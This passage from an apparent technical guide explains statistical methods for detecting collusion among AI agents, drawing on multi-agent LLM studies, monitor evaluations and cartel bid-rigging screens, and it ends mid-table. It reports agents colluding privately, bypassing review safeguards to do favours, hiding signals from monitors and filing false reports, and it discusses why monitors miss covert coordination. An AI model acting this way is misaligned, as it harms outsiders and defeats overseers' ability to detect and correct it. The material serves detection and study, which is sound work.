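Conditional mutual information expresses the same idea as a quantity. If A and C now stand for whether each agent acted on a given day, and Z for the type of day, it is

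$$I(A;C\mid Z)=\sum_{a,c,z} p(a,c,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,c\mid z)}{p(a\mid z)\,p(c\mid z)}$$

The fraction compares how often a combination of actions occurs with how often it would occur if the agents were independent on that type of day. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. When the calendar is left out of the formula, A's record gives 0.136 bits of information about C's. Including the calendar reduces this to less than 0.001 bits. The measure works for more than two agents and for actions with more than two possible values.

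Some common causes, such as workload, vary continuously and do not divide the nights into two groups. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) studies tests that shuffle data only within groups of similar cases, which can be as small as two. The investigator could rank the nights by workload, pair adjacent nights and randomly swap C's actions within the pairs. The paper shows that using such small groups causes only a limited loss of detection power, provided that behaviour changes smoothly with the common cause.

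### What the month-end test could have missed

A acted on 15 of the 20 month-end days and C on 16, so they had to share at least 11 days and could share at most 15. Chance would produce 13 or more shared days about a quarter of the time, so only 14 or 15 would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. The agents could have been coordinating on month-end days without the test detecting it.

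*PACE* (2026), which studies whether teams of language models gain anything by communicating, deals with this problem by using a positive control, a case built so that an effect is possible. Its test items split the evidence among five agents so that an agent relying only on its own share would choose the wrong candidate, although the combined evidence favours the right one. Finding no benefit from communication in other cases is informative only if the same measurement could have detected a benefit in this one. The insurer's investigator can do something similar by altering a copy of the records so that C follows A on a few extra days, then checking whether the test detects the change.

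The ordinary days are more informative because neither agent has much calendar-related reason to act on them. Two shared days among those 180 would happen by chance less than once in 250 times, so they would deserve more attention than the 12 at month-end.

Controlling for a variable can also hide collusion. If A and C had agreed to act at month-end because the staff were too busy to notice, controlling for the calendar would erase the evidence of their agreement. So the investigator needs to know why the agents work at month-end. If a manager wrote the schedule before the first shared export, the calendar would be an innocent explanation.

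*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that, for continuous data, conditional independence cannot be tested without further assumptions. If a test keeps its false alarms to 5% in every possible case of conditional independence, it will detect any real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, considers a weaker requirement, that the false-alarm rate settle at 5% as the data grow. Even then, no test eventually detects every dependence, although one can detect all those above a chosen strength. The month-end example avoids this problem because its common cause has only two values. To control for workload, the investigator has to assume that the agents behave much the same on nights with similar workloads, and should state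 this assumption in the findings.

### Campaigns and crowds on social media

Researchers who look for covert campaigns on social media have struggled for years to rule out common causes. Accounts run by one operator may all share a link within minutes of each other, but thousands of strangers do the same when news breaks.

*Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied accounts that Twitter had linked to governments and reported intentional, strategic interaction among thirteen states. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) added a control group, which the earlier study lacked, of ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics in the same period. The accounts from Qatar and those from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had looked connected, but their interactions were not significantly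 stronger than those of the control accounts (p = 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies). Across 197 comparisons, the study found no significant link between any two states. For the insurer, a natural control group would be other agents with the same model and calendar but no access to the shared folder.

Account activity also matters. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) compares each pair of accounts with simulated pairs that post just as much and choose from equally popular items. In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 out of 1. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the busier one, because accounts that use hundreds of popular hashtags inevitably overlap. An insurer's agents that handle thousands of files a night will overlap in the same way. The best version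 of the method ranked a campaign account above an ordinary one about 75% of the time on average, but in one Iranian campaign most versions did worse than chance.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, show how much a finding of coordination depends on the null model. They examined the timing of actions in 26 known campaigns. When the null model preserved only the period in which each account was active, 81% of the networks they built had an easily detectable signal. This fell to 54% when the model accounted for each account's daily and weekly habits, and to 36% when it instead accounted for the timing of all activity on each item, and therefore for crowds reacting to news.

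The crowd-based null model can also explain away real coordination, so it is not automatically the most careful choice. When only two accounts had acted on an item, the model could draw only on those two accounts' own times, so nothing they did could look unusual. An investigator with three agents has the same problem and needs timings from outside the group. Iannucci and colleagues also found that search methods nearly always returned a cluster of accounts more tightly linked than chance predicted, even when that cluster was not the campaign, so a tight cluster of agents in a log is a poor reason to accuse them.

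### Coordination in a game without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies these ideas to language models playing a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. This feedback is a common cause of their next guesses. If every agent responds to "too high" by going lower, the total drops too far and then swings back and forth around the target. To succeed, the agents have to respond differently from one another.

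Riedl measured synergy, the information about a group's next moves that agents provide only in combination. Agents' individual habits and their shared feedback can both make synergy appear where there is none, so he compared the results with several null models. One shuffled which agent had made which guess, to break up any stable roles. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which kept each agent's rhythm but destroyed the alignment between agents. He also removed the time trend and tested the results against a baseline without coordination.

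Synergy remained above these baselines in all three versions of the game, across 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. But that did not mean that the agents were working together towards the target. In groups with plain instructions, and in groups where each agent had an invented personality, Riedl could predict almost nothing about the group's next error from the guesses of three agents taken together. Those guesses helped predict the error only when the prompt also told agents to think about what others might do. Even those groups did not solve the task significantly more often.

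On one of Riedl's main measures, only about 3.5% of groups individually had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance alone. The strong evidence came from pooling hundreds of groups. An investigator usually has one group and one incident, and estimates of mutual information from short records tend to be too high. Riedl's method is therefore better suited to testing whether a type of system tends to coordinate than to deciding whether specific agents did so in a single incident.

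### Causes that nobody recorded

A null model can account only for causes that the investigator has thought of and can measure. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that researchers who only observe a network generally cannot separate friends' influence on one another from the traits that made them friends without strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that friends tend to share surroundings, which can affect them all at once. Agents that work together usually share both traits and surroundings, because the same company chose their models, wrote their prompts and gave them the same folders.

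Fortuna and Bertalanič found such a cause in their own data. After controlling for the question, they still found a correlation of 0.65 between teammates' errors for one model. This was because some runs had used a different version of the prompt, and every agent in a run received the same version. When they compared agents within the same run, the correlation disappeared. Someone who did not know about the second version could easily have concluded that teammates were influencing one another.

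An experiment can rule out hidden causes better than any list of them. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. The prompts called it a workspace but didn't disclose that all four agents shared it. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation. With the shared store, both reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version built independently by another researcher. When each agent had a private store and everything else stayed the same, both did so in 0 of 50 runs in each version. Unrecorded similarities between the agents cannot explain the difference, because they were present in both conditions.

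The same study describes an accident that looks like communication. Two agents with unrelated tasks each had to find the eighth term of a sequence, and both saved their result as "eighth_term", so the second result overwrote the first. When the first agent looked up its note, it found the other agent's 77, recognised this as wrong and submitted its own answer, 52. A simple count of who read whose notes would include this as contact between agents. Investigators should check whether the information was useful to the agent that read it.

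### Agents that predict one another

Agents that share a model may be able to coordinate without communicating, because each can work out what the other will do by considering what it would do itself. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told models only that the other player was running the same model, then had them play a single round without messages. They scored the results on a scale where 0 was the worst symmetric equilibrium (a standard game-theoretic benchmark for play without coordination) and 1 was the best joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. Smaller models did less well, and several came close to the worst possible result when the players had to choose different actions. Coordination was much weaker in games between teams, which the researchers ran only with the smaller models.

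Models can make matching choices without trying to coordinate. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models and people the same lists of possible answers. When told only to pick one, the models agreed with each other more often than the people did. Their advantage shrank when both groups were told to coordinate, and people did clearly better on one of the two sets of questions. Models from the same family agreed more often than mixed groups.

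Identical actions by identical models are therefore weak evidence that the agents agreed to act together. An undeclared division of labour is somewhat stronger evidence, since copies of a model tend to make the same choice and get in each other's way. But it doesn't prove that the agents exchanged messages, because Riedl's agents developed distinct roles without doing so.

An empty message log does not rule out collusion either. In Anthropic's pricing game, sellers with no direct channel used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. If A exports files because it expects C to publish them, the two may be coordinating even though neither has sent a message. Controlling for their shared model would hide this, since sharing a model lets A predict what C will do. The investigator can instead tell a copy of A that C is switched off and see whether the copy still exports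 the files.

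## Reading the messages and checking them against the actions

When agents write to each other, their messages are the most direct evidence of what they were trying to do. They are also easy to misread, because colluding agents, like any team, mostly write about who will do what, when, and with which files.

### What to look for in a message log

Analysts often start with a message graph, in which each agent is a node and each link runs from a sender to a recipient. In the insurer's comment thread, C wrote to B, B replied to C, and A joined in to offer customer files. The analyst then marks which messages assign a step, which ones accept, and how soon an action followed. The analyst can also check what each message contributes to the recipient's assigned task. B merges files, so it needs to know which files and in what format, but not what the partner site's filter rejects.

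Software can compare such a graph with normal traffic. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from harmless runs how messages usually affect a team, then estimates each new message's effect before it arrives and intercepts messages whose effects don't fit the pattern. In a pilot with six agents, the researchers attacked one agent through its tools. No single agent's state shifted by more than 3%, but the team's overall state shifted by about 52%, which is a good reason to examine the agents' messages together. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a detector that scores how anomalous each agent is, based on its messages and the communication graph, and marks the words that contributed most to the score so a reviewer can check why it flagged the agent.

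Both systems look for agents that an attacker has compromised. They are less suited to detecting collusion because they flag departures from normal traffic. If B and C had been making arrangements for months, the software would have learned to treat their exchange as normal, but it would flag the product manager's workflow as abnormal the day after she introduced it.

Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, shows how much the results of a search depend on its terms. The data come from a small German wiki that thousands of agents, describing themselves as OpenAI models, used as a message board in mid-2026 to pass one another answers to research tasks. (This was separate from the Hugging Face attack, in which agents also used a message board.) A first search for general terms such as "message", "send" and "reply" matched only 33 of 13,692 page edits. After reading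 samples and adding the agents' own vocabulary, including "relay" and "cohort", Murtuza matched 4,320, or 31.6%. All 132 matches in a sample contained at least one of the more reliable terms, which supports the search but doesn't prove that every matching edit passed on an answer.

Murtuza also tested the timing of the edits by taking pairs made to the same page within 24 hours and counting how many came from two different agents. The first version of this test kept only pairs from different agents before comparing them with randomly shuffled names. All 2,286,667 pairs therefore counted as coordination, and the p-value was 0.0005 regardless of what the agents had done. In the corrected version, 88.55% of 27,162 pairs involved different agents, significantly fewer than expected by chance. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to pages they were already working on. An investigator relying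 on this statistic alone would have found no sign of coordination on a board where agents were openly passing each other answers. The test also had limited power to detect moderate coordination among the 606 agents it covered.

### Why teamwork and collusion look alike

Zeng and Rudzicz searched 1,869 private messages between two colluding players in 31 games of Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game. They used automatic text patterns, so the percentages are approximate:

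| Content | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Tells the partner what to do | 93.3% |
| Reveals the sender's own cards | 79.6% |
| Agrees not to challenge the partner | 73.7% |
| Names an opponent to eliminate | 73.6% |

A good handover between A and B consists of instructions and information the other agent lacks, so the two most common kinds of content would appear there too. Even a pact not to challenge each other could be innocent in a company where the agents' owners had decided who reviews whose work. The pact is suspicious here because the players are supposed to be rivals.

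Designed workflows have almost all of the structure of collusion, including requests, acceptances, divided roles and bursts of messages before a joint action. Collusion differs in using an unauthorised channel, pursuing an unauthorised aim, or hiding something from the people the agents work for. Establishing any of these requires evidence from outside the messages, and none is conclusive by itself.

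A private channel is the easiest to check, because the declared workflow should list the channels that agents may use. But privacy alone reveals little about the agents' purpose. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committee discussions, including 600 in which some members had private instructions and a private channel but an honest motive. In just 2% of those discussions, all of these members voted for the option that colluders would have pushed. A monitor that flagged every private conversation would have raised a false alarm in nearly all 600.

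The investigator can check for concealment by comparing what agents tell each other with what they tell people. Suppose B writes to C that it will drop the label, but its nightly report to staff states that all labels are intact. A designed workflow would give B no reason to write this false report, though a badly written report template could produce the same sentence every night. A lack of concealment doesn't clear the agents, since the insurer's comment thread was open to every employee.

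The aim is hardest to judge, partly because agents also break procedure to be helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each agent could edit only its own files and had to send any other change to a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, an agent that needed a change in another agent's file could ask that agent to make it. Although the agents shared no reward and nobody told them to help, across four models they made such changes for each other in 58.8% of runs on the researchers' own benchmark and 95% on one adapted from real repositories. On tasks that contained a trap, 43.7% of the changes made this way harmed an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed.

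The log of a favour shows a request, an acceptance, an unauthorised route around a safeguard, and sometimes harm to outsiders. But the agents' owners wanted the requesting agent to finish its task and objected only to the method, so a favour is a breach of procedure, not coordination towards an unwanted end. It also helps to know who the request was addressed to. Choudhury and colleagues distinguish between favours that an agent asked a colleague to do and favours that the colleague volunteered after reading a request meant only for the reviewer.

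At the insurer, the exchange between B and C could look like a favour, since C's job is to post tables and B's change helps it do so. A's offer is harder to explain this way. Nobody had asked C to post customer data, and A suggested it because customer files make the largest tables, which raise the agents' scores. A's message is therefore better evidence of the agents' aim than the other two, even though it doesn't mention the label.

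### Measuring what the actions cost

Messages can show that agents planned something, but not that they did it. Colosseum, the auditing framework by Nakamura and colleagues, compares agents' messages with their actions. Its three kinds of task are sharing out software jobs, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies between hospital departments. In each, a formula gives the team's score for every possible combination of choices. Each agent has only some of the information, such as its own skills or queue. The agents exchange messages for several rounds and then commit to their choices. Because the researchers know the formula, they can calculate what the team would have scored if some agents had chosen differently, without rerunning the conversation.

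The full version of the regret formula separates the choices of the suspected group, S, from everyone else's:

$$F(x^{*}) - F(\tilde{x}_S,\ \bar{x}_{-S}) \ge \Delta$$

As before, F is the score, x* is the reference outcome and Δ is the threshold. The group's choice is x̃_S, and x̄_{−S} is a baseline choice by everyone else. The baseline prevents the others' mistakes from counting against the group.

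Suppose three other agents at the insurer, K, L and M, each pick one job for the morning. They would earn these points:

| Agent | Claims | Letters | Complaints | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| L | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| M | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

If two agents pick the same job, the first to commit gets the points and the other gets none. The team normally finds the best arrangement, which gives complaints to K, letters to L and claims to M, for a total of 6 + 6 + 9 = 21. One morning, K and L privately agree that K should take claims just before M does. K earns 7, L earns 6 and M earns 0, for a total of 13. The regret is 21 − 13 = 8, so K and L are collusive by this formula at any threshold up to 8.

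Colosseum also measures who bears the loss. An agent's individual regret is the most it could have earned if everyone else's choices stayed the same, minus what it did earn. K and L could not have earned more, so their regret is 0. M could have earned 5 points by filing, so its regret is 5. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the group, which here is 5 − 0 = 5.

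As with the insurer's leak, the numbers would be the same without a conspiracy, for example if K had picked claims because it overlooked a message from M.

To tell these cases apart, Colosseum also has a language model, GPT-5.4 in most tests, rate the messages from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion is central to the discussion). It averages the model's ratings across three versions of the question. Three people also rated 36 of the transcripts. On the simplest version, which asks whether collusion occurred, the model ranked the transcripts much as the people did, with a rank correlation of 0.669, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On the versions about tampering with other agents' decisions and about deceiving them, the correlation was only 0.371 and 0.416. The people also agreed with one another less on those two versions.

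The two measures together give four possible results:

| | Actions favour the group | Actions do not favour the group |
|---|---|---|
| Messages show a plan | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| Messages show no plan | Hidden collusion, or chance | No sign of collusion |

### Plans that agents did not carry out

Nakamura and colleagues found several cases of attempted collusion, which they also call "collusion on paper". Agents running on the model Kimi-K2 agreed in private to work for each other's benefit, then picked jobs that brought them little. To test whether this was because other agents had already taken the good jobs, the researchers let the colluders choose first. The colluders still made no significant gain, even though better choices were available.

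Some groups lacked the power to carry out their plans. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually got what they wanted, while groups made up only of departments often failed. Other colluders interfered with each other. When agents tried to influence the rest of the team by claiming authority or offering a trade, two colluders sometimes went for the same job. In the worst cases, the group's regret rose to more than two and a half times its level without persuasion.

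A plan in the messages is therefore good evidence of what the agents intended but weaker evidence of what caused the harm. Suppose B promised C that it would drop the label, but the standard file format had no column for labels and would have removed it anyway. The agents would have planned the leak, but the file format would have caused it by accident.

Private messages sometimes clearly matter. Nakamura and colleagues had a language model read the private channel of agents instructed to collude, and use the public board to report any arrangement it found. Across 40 pairs of runs, the average coalition advantage was 3.80 without this auditor and 0.42 with it. But the researchers had instructed the auditor to flag any private agreement about who would take which job, whatever its effect on others. At a company where agents are supposed to divide up work in private, it would also flag the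 intended workflow.

### Was the unprompted collusion just poor coordination?

Colosseum claims that agents collude without anyone asking them to. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, described it neutrally, and left the rest of the instructions unchanged. They tested each of nineteen models on the same ten random set-ups, with and without the channel, and compared the results.

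With the channel, the pair's coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but the judge's score rose by at least one point in only 2. The main text takes this as a sign of hidden collusion, which shows in the agents' actions but not in their messages. However, the two thresholds are unequal, because any increase in advantage counts, while the judge's score has to rise by a full point. If the channel had no effect, about half of the models would still show an increase in advantage by chance, and 11 or more of the 19 would do so about one time in three.

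The paper's appendix has a better test, which averages the changes across models:

| Measure | Average change with the private channel | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score (0 to 5) | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

The agents' conversations changed, but there was no detectable change in who gained from their actions. This is the opposite of hidden collusion, so the appendix describes the result mainly as attempted collusion.

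Even that may be too strong, given what the agents wrote. In the paper's example of an unprompted private message, one agent claims a job that suits its skills, agrees that its partner should take a cheaper one, and suggests they avoid duplicating work. The team is supposed to do this on the public channel. On the judge's simplest scale, a score of 2 still means coordination that could be normal cooperation, and the average increase was half a point.

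The private channel also lets the pair talk more, which should help them get in each other's way less often. They may therefore do better than their colleagues without trying to harm anyone. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the added communication. A fairer comparison would give the same two agents the same number of extra messages in public. If their advantage disappeared, it probably came from the channel's privacy.

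The best evidence for the researchers' view comes from GPT-4.1-mini. In 50 set-ups, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 4.30. But the researchers chose this model because it had already shown a large effect in the first round, and they call the result exploratory. Better coordination within the pair could also explain the increase.

The same measures do respond to collusion. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, which would happen by chance only about once in a hundred times. The judge's score also rose by at least a point in 15 models. The unprompted results therefore look more like ordinary coordination, some of it poor, than collusion.

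An investigator also has to work out which agents might be colluding, which Colosseum assumes the auditor already knows. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and on any given night one pair will have done better than the rest. Choosing that pair and then calculating its advantage would make luck look like collusion. The investigator should identify the suspected group from other evidence, such as the message graph, before looking at who gained.

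### How much a clean transcript is worth

Finding nothing suspicious in the messages is reassuring only to the extent that the reader would have noticed collusion. Mohsin and Rahman had two language models read the public part of committee discussions. In some discussions, a group was secretly pushing one option. Others were innocent, including the look-alikes with honest private coordination. When the models read everything up to the vote, they rated a collusive discussion as more suspicious than an innocent one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of innocent discussions, one model detected 10% of the collusion attempts and the other 25%. Part of the reason is that in 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the group's option in public.

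The better reader would find nothing in 75 out of 100 collusive discussions and in 99 out of 100 innocent ones. An investigator who initially thought collusion and innocence were equally likely should still put the probability of collusion at 75 / (75 + 99), or about 43%, after the reader finds nothing. These readers were fairly small models, and a stronger one might do better, but it would have to catch most attempts before a clean transcript came close to showing that the agents were innocent.

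After the vote, the same two models seemed excellent, ranking collusive discussions above innocent ones 97% of the time. But the test counted collusion as successful only if every colluder voted for the group's option, so the votes revealed which discussions were collusive. Similarly, in a real investigation, a reviewer who knows that customer data leaked will find C's comment about labels more sinister than a reviewer who doesn't. The investigator can reduce this bias by removing everything after the harmful step and mixing the thread with threads from harmless nights before a person or model reads it.

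How much of the conversation the reader sees also matters. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested whether language models could spot an AI assistant that was undermining three human teammates in a trivia game. Given ten rounds of chat and decisions, GPT-4.1 and o3 were correct about 81 to 82% of the time. Given a single round, every model without special training judged every sample to be harmless. The study involved one saboteur rather than a group, and the models are now old, but the result is a reason not to ask a model to check messages one by one, since C's comment on its own is just a remark about a filter.

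Messages can also carry hidden or deniable meaning. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as monitors of exchanges in which the agents had no guidance on signalling. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitors caught only 17 to 45% of the successful exchanges.

Reading works much better when agents don't try to hide what they are doing. Mohsin and Rahman also tried a simple classifier based on word counts on conversations from another study, where agents reviewing each other's work had begun to collude openly. It ranked collusive conversations above honest ones 89% of the time. A clean transcript is therefore stronger evidence against collusion if the agents had no reason to conceal anything. At the insurer, that would depend on whether B and C knew about the rule against removing labels and whether they knew that anyone read the thread.

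### Agents that belong to different organisations

So far, the investigator could read every agent's messages. Suppose instead that A belongs to the insurer, B to a data contractor and C to the partner site. Each company can see its own agent's prompts and reasoning but only the outward behaviour of the other two. Ghanem (2026) proposes a detector for this situation in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*. The method is "black-box", meaning that it works without access to the models themselves.

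The monitor sees the messages, tool calls and timing of some or all of the agents, and combines five kinds of evidence:

- whether an agent's output helps predict the outcome over many runs, measured by mutual information
- whether the result changes when one shuffles the agents' identities
- whether the wording departs from what is usual in that context
- whether the timing and rate of actions form unusual patterns
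- whether the same is true of the order and content of tool calls

A classifier turns these into one score. The monitor then runs the detector on cases without collusion and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them, or 0.1% in a stricter version, trigger an alarm.

Ghanem's paper offers a design and a theoretical argument but no evidence of how well the detector works. It labels the figures in the results tables "illustrative placeholders" for experiments still to come, and the false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% are targets.

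The design also assumes that the monitor knows how the task is structured and has runs it knows to be honest, and that new honest runs will resemble those. A researcher in a laboratory decides which agents collude, but across three companies it isn't clear who could certify that no agents colluded on a past night. The colluders may know how the detector works, but the design assumes they don't know which honest runs set its threshold.

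The theoretical argument gives an upper limit on what any such monitor can achieve. Let α be the false-alarm rate, and let ε be the relative entropy between honest and collusive behaviour as the monitor sees it, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Then

$$\text{detection rate} \le \alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

A monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate only by as much as the two kinds of behaviour differ in probability. Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to the square root of ε/2. If ε is 0.005 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no monitor can detect more than 1% + 5% = 6% of collusion cases. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, and each message adds to the evidence independently, the limit falls to 3.5%.

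A longer record can raise the limit, because relative entropy adds up over independent observations. With a hundred independent nights like this one, ε would be 0.5 and the limit 51%, though a monitor may fall well short of that.

Even a detector that reached the ceiling would not show that the agents had an unauthorised aim. A shared month-end calendar or a lawful contract between the companies can make one agent's behaviour predict another's. Shuffling identities would also change the result in a workflow designed so that one agent approves what the others do. Before treating an alarm as a sign of collusion, the three companies would have to compare their schedules and contracts, and each might have commercial reasons to refuse.

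## Statistical screens from cartel detection

Companies that cannot read the messages of one another's agents face the same problem as a competition authority, because firms that rig bids usually agree to do so in private. Economists have therefore developed ways to infer collusion from the bids alone. These methods, called screens, are statistical tests on observed behaviour that flag cases for investigation but do not prove collusion.

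Most statistical screens for cartels concern procurement auctions. For example, when a city wants a road paved, firms submit sealed bids, and the lowest bidder gets the job at the price it bid. The city often sets a reserve price, which is the most it will pay. Firms in a bidding ring decide beforehand which of them will win, and the others submit higher bids, called cover bids, to make the auction look competitive.

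### Bids that don't follow costs

A firm that wants a job has to estimate its cost, while a firm submitting a cover bid only has to bid more than the chosen winner. Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, used this difference to study road-paving contracts. They compared the bids with measures of cost, such as each firm's distance from the site and existing workload. For firms outside the bidding ring, both the bids and their ranking were related to costs, but the ranking of the higher bids within the ring was not.

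One test for bid rigging estimates how costs affect bids twice, once from which firm bid lowest and once from the ranking of all the bids. If every firm is competing, the two estimates should agree, because the losing firms set their bids in the same way as the winner. When firms collude, the order of the losing bids is largely arbitrary, so the estimates differ.

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, turned the same intuition into two conditions that competitive bids must satisfy. One is conditional independence, meaning that the bids must be independent given everything the firms can see about one another's costs, just as A's and C's working days were independent given the calendar. Cover bids tend to violate this condition because the losers base their bids on the winner's.

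The other condition, exchangeability, requires that only costs affect how a firm bids, so a firm should bid just as aggressively against any two rivals with the same costs. Members of a ring often violate this condition by bidding less aggressively against each other than against outsiders.

Bajari and Ye applied both tests to contracts for seal-coating roads in the American Midwest. Most firms passed. Two pairs, with one firm in common, failed at least one test, and the authorities had previously sanctioned the owners of all three firms for bid rigging. But when they compared full models of competition and collusion, Bajari and Ye found a probability of competition close to 1, because the collusive models implied profit margins much higher than two experts who ran businesses in the industry considered plausible. This conclusion depends heavily on the experts' judgment, and Bajari and Ye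 do not treat it as proof.

They also concede that a clever cartel could pass both tests. For example, each member could work out an honest bid and add 10%. The bids would still follow costs, and no member would treat another differently from an outsider, but the city would pay 10% too much.

### Winning bids with no close rivals

The independence test requires the analyst to know what the firms knew. If two firms hear that asphalt will soon cost more and the analyst does not, their bids will rise together and look rigged. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, designed a test that works whatever the bidders know.

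Suppose a firm has cost c and wins with probability D(b) if it bids b. Its expected profit is (b − c)D(b). If it is competing and chooses b over some higher bid b′, then b must be at least as profitable:

$$(b-c)\,D(b) \ \ge\ (b'-c)\,D(b')$$

Rearranging gives

$$b\,D(b) - b'D(b') \ \ge\ c\,[D(b)-D(b')] \ \ge\ 0$$

The last step holds because costs cannot be negative and a higher bid cannot improve the chance of winning. So if a firm raises its bids by 1%, its chance of winning must fall by at least about 1% of its previous value. For example, a firm that wins 20% of its auctions should then win at most 19.8%.

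Now suppose the closest losing bid is usually 3% above the winning one. The winner could have bid 1% more and still won, so it repeatedly gives up profit, which a competing firm has no reason to do. In a ring, the gap makes sense because the losers deliberately bid higher to make sure the chosen firm wins.

These bids become public after each auction, so a firm's estimates of its chances should match the results on average over many auctions, even if it misjudges single auctions and costs and information keep changing. The analyst must choose the sample using only facts the firm knew when it bid. For example, the sample could be all the auctions in one city, but not just the auctions the firm won, because its chance of winning those would appear to be 100%.

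Chassang and colleagues examined about 7,100 municipal and 78,000 national government auctions in Japan. In both sets, surprisingly few losing bids were close to the winning bid. This shortage was much smaller in national auctions with low bids, where collusion is less likely. Japan's competition authority had investigated four bidding rings in the national data, and in three of them the shortage disappeared after the investigation began. The exception was a group of concrete suppliers that at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

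In the same data, a firm could also have more than quadrupled its chance of winning by cutting its bid by 2%. On its own, this could mean that margins were too thin to allow a cut. But a firm with thin margins has even more reason to raise its bid when no rival bid is close, so the two patterns are harder to explain together than separately.

In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, the test based only on a tiny increase in bids showed that at most 87% of bids could have been competitive. Adding the 2% cut and assuming that firms earned at least 2.5% above cost lowered this limit to 40%. Failing the test does not establish collusion, because firms with persistently wrong beliefs about their rivals would fail too. The test also cannot distinguish firms with an explicit agreement from firms that have learned to avoid competing without one.

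### Firms that barely win and firms that barely lose

Bidding rings often take turns winning contracts, but rotation is a poor sign of collusion. A firm that has just won a large contract may have no spare workers, which raises its costs and makes it less likely to win the next one. The test for missing bids cannot account for this because it assumes that winning one contract does not change the cost of another.

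Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, separate the two explanations by looking at near ties. When one firm wins by a tiny amount, the other could easily have won instead, because pricing a construction project means estimating hundreds of items, and a slightly different guess about the price of gravel would have changed the winner. So without collusion, busy firms should win about half of their near ties, even if they lose most auctions.

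In the notation used above, the chance that a firm wins, given that its bid b is within a small amount ε of its best rival's, is

$$\frac{D(b)-D(b+\varepsilon)}{D(b-\varepsilon)-D(b+\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

The numerator is the probability that the rival's bid falls just above b, in which case the firm wins. The denominator is the probability that the rival's bid falls just above or just below b. If the two cases are about equally likely, say 2% each, the ratio is 2/4, or one half. The ratio stays about one half whatever the firm's backlog (the amount of work it has recently won).

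The test has four steps:

1. For each firm in each auction, subtract the lowest rival bid from the firm's own bid and divide by the reserve price. The result is negative if the firm won and positive if it lost.
2. Add up the contracts the firm won in the previous 90 days, and compare the total with the firm's own average so that large firms do not dominate.
3. Fit a line to the backlogs of the winners and follow it to the point where the margin of victory reaches zero. Do the same for the losers.
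4. Compare the two values at zero. Competition implies that they are equal, while rotation within a ring implies that the narrow losers have more work.

The method works for other ways of sharing out contracts too. Kawai and colleagues first tried it on auctions to supply milk to schools in Ohio, where dairies near Cincinnati had agreed not to undercut whichever firm already served a school district. The existing supplier won 86% of the auctions in which only accused dairies bid and 81% of those in which none did, so the overall figures barely distinguish the cartel from its competitors. In near ties, the difference was clear. Narrow winners in the cartel's auctions were 37.9 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to be the existing supplier. In the other auctions the gap was 6.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. (These figures leave out two years in which the cartel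 broke down.)

They then applied the test to about 11,000 construction auctions in 16 Japanese municipalities. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto (2022), in *A Study of Bid-rigging in Procurement Auctions*, used it on public works in Indonesia, measuring backlog on a logarithmic scale instead of against each firm's average. The table gives the results for work won in the previous 90 days:

| Auctions | Extra backlog of narrow losers | Statistically significant |
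|---|---|---|
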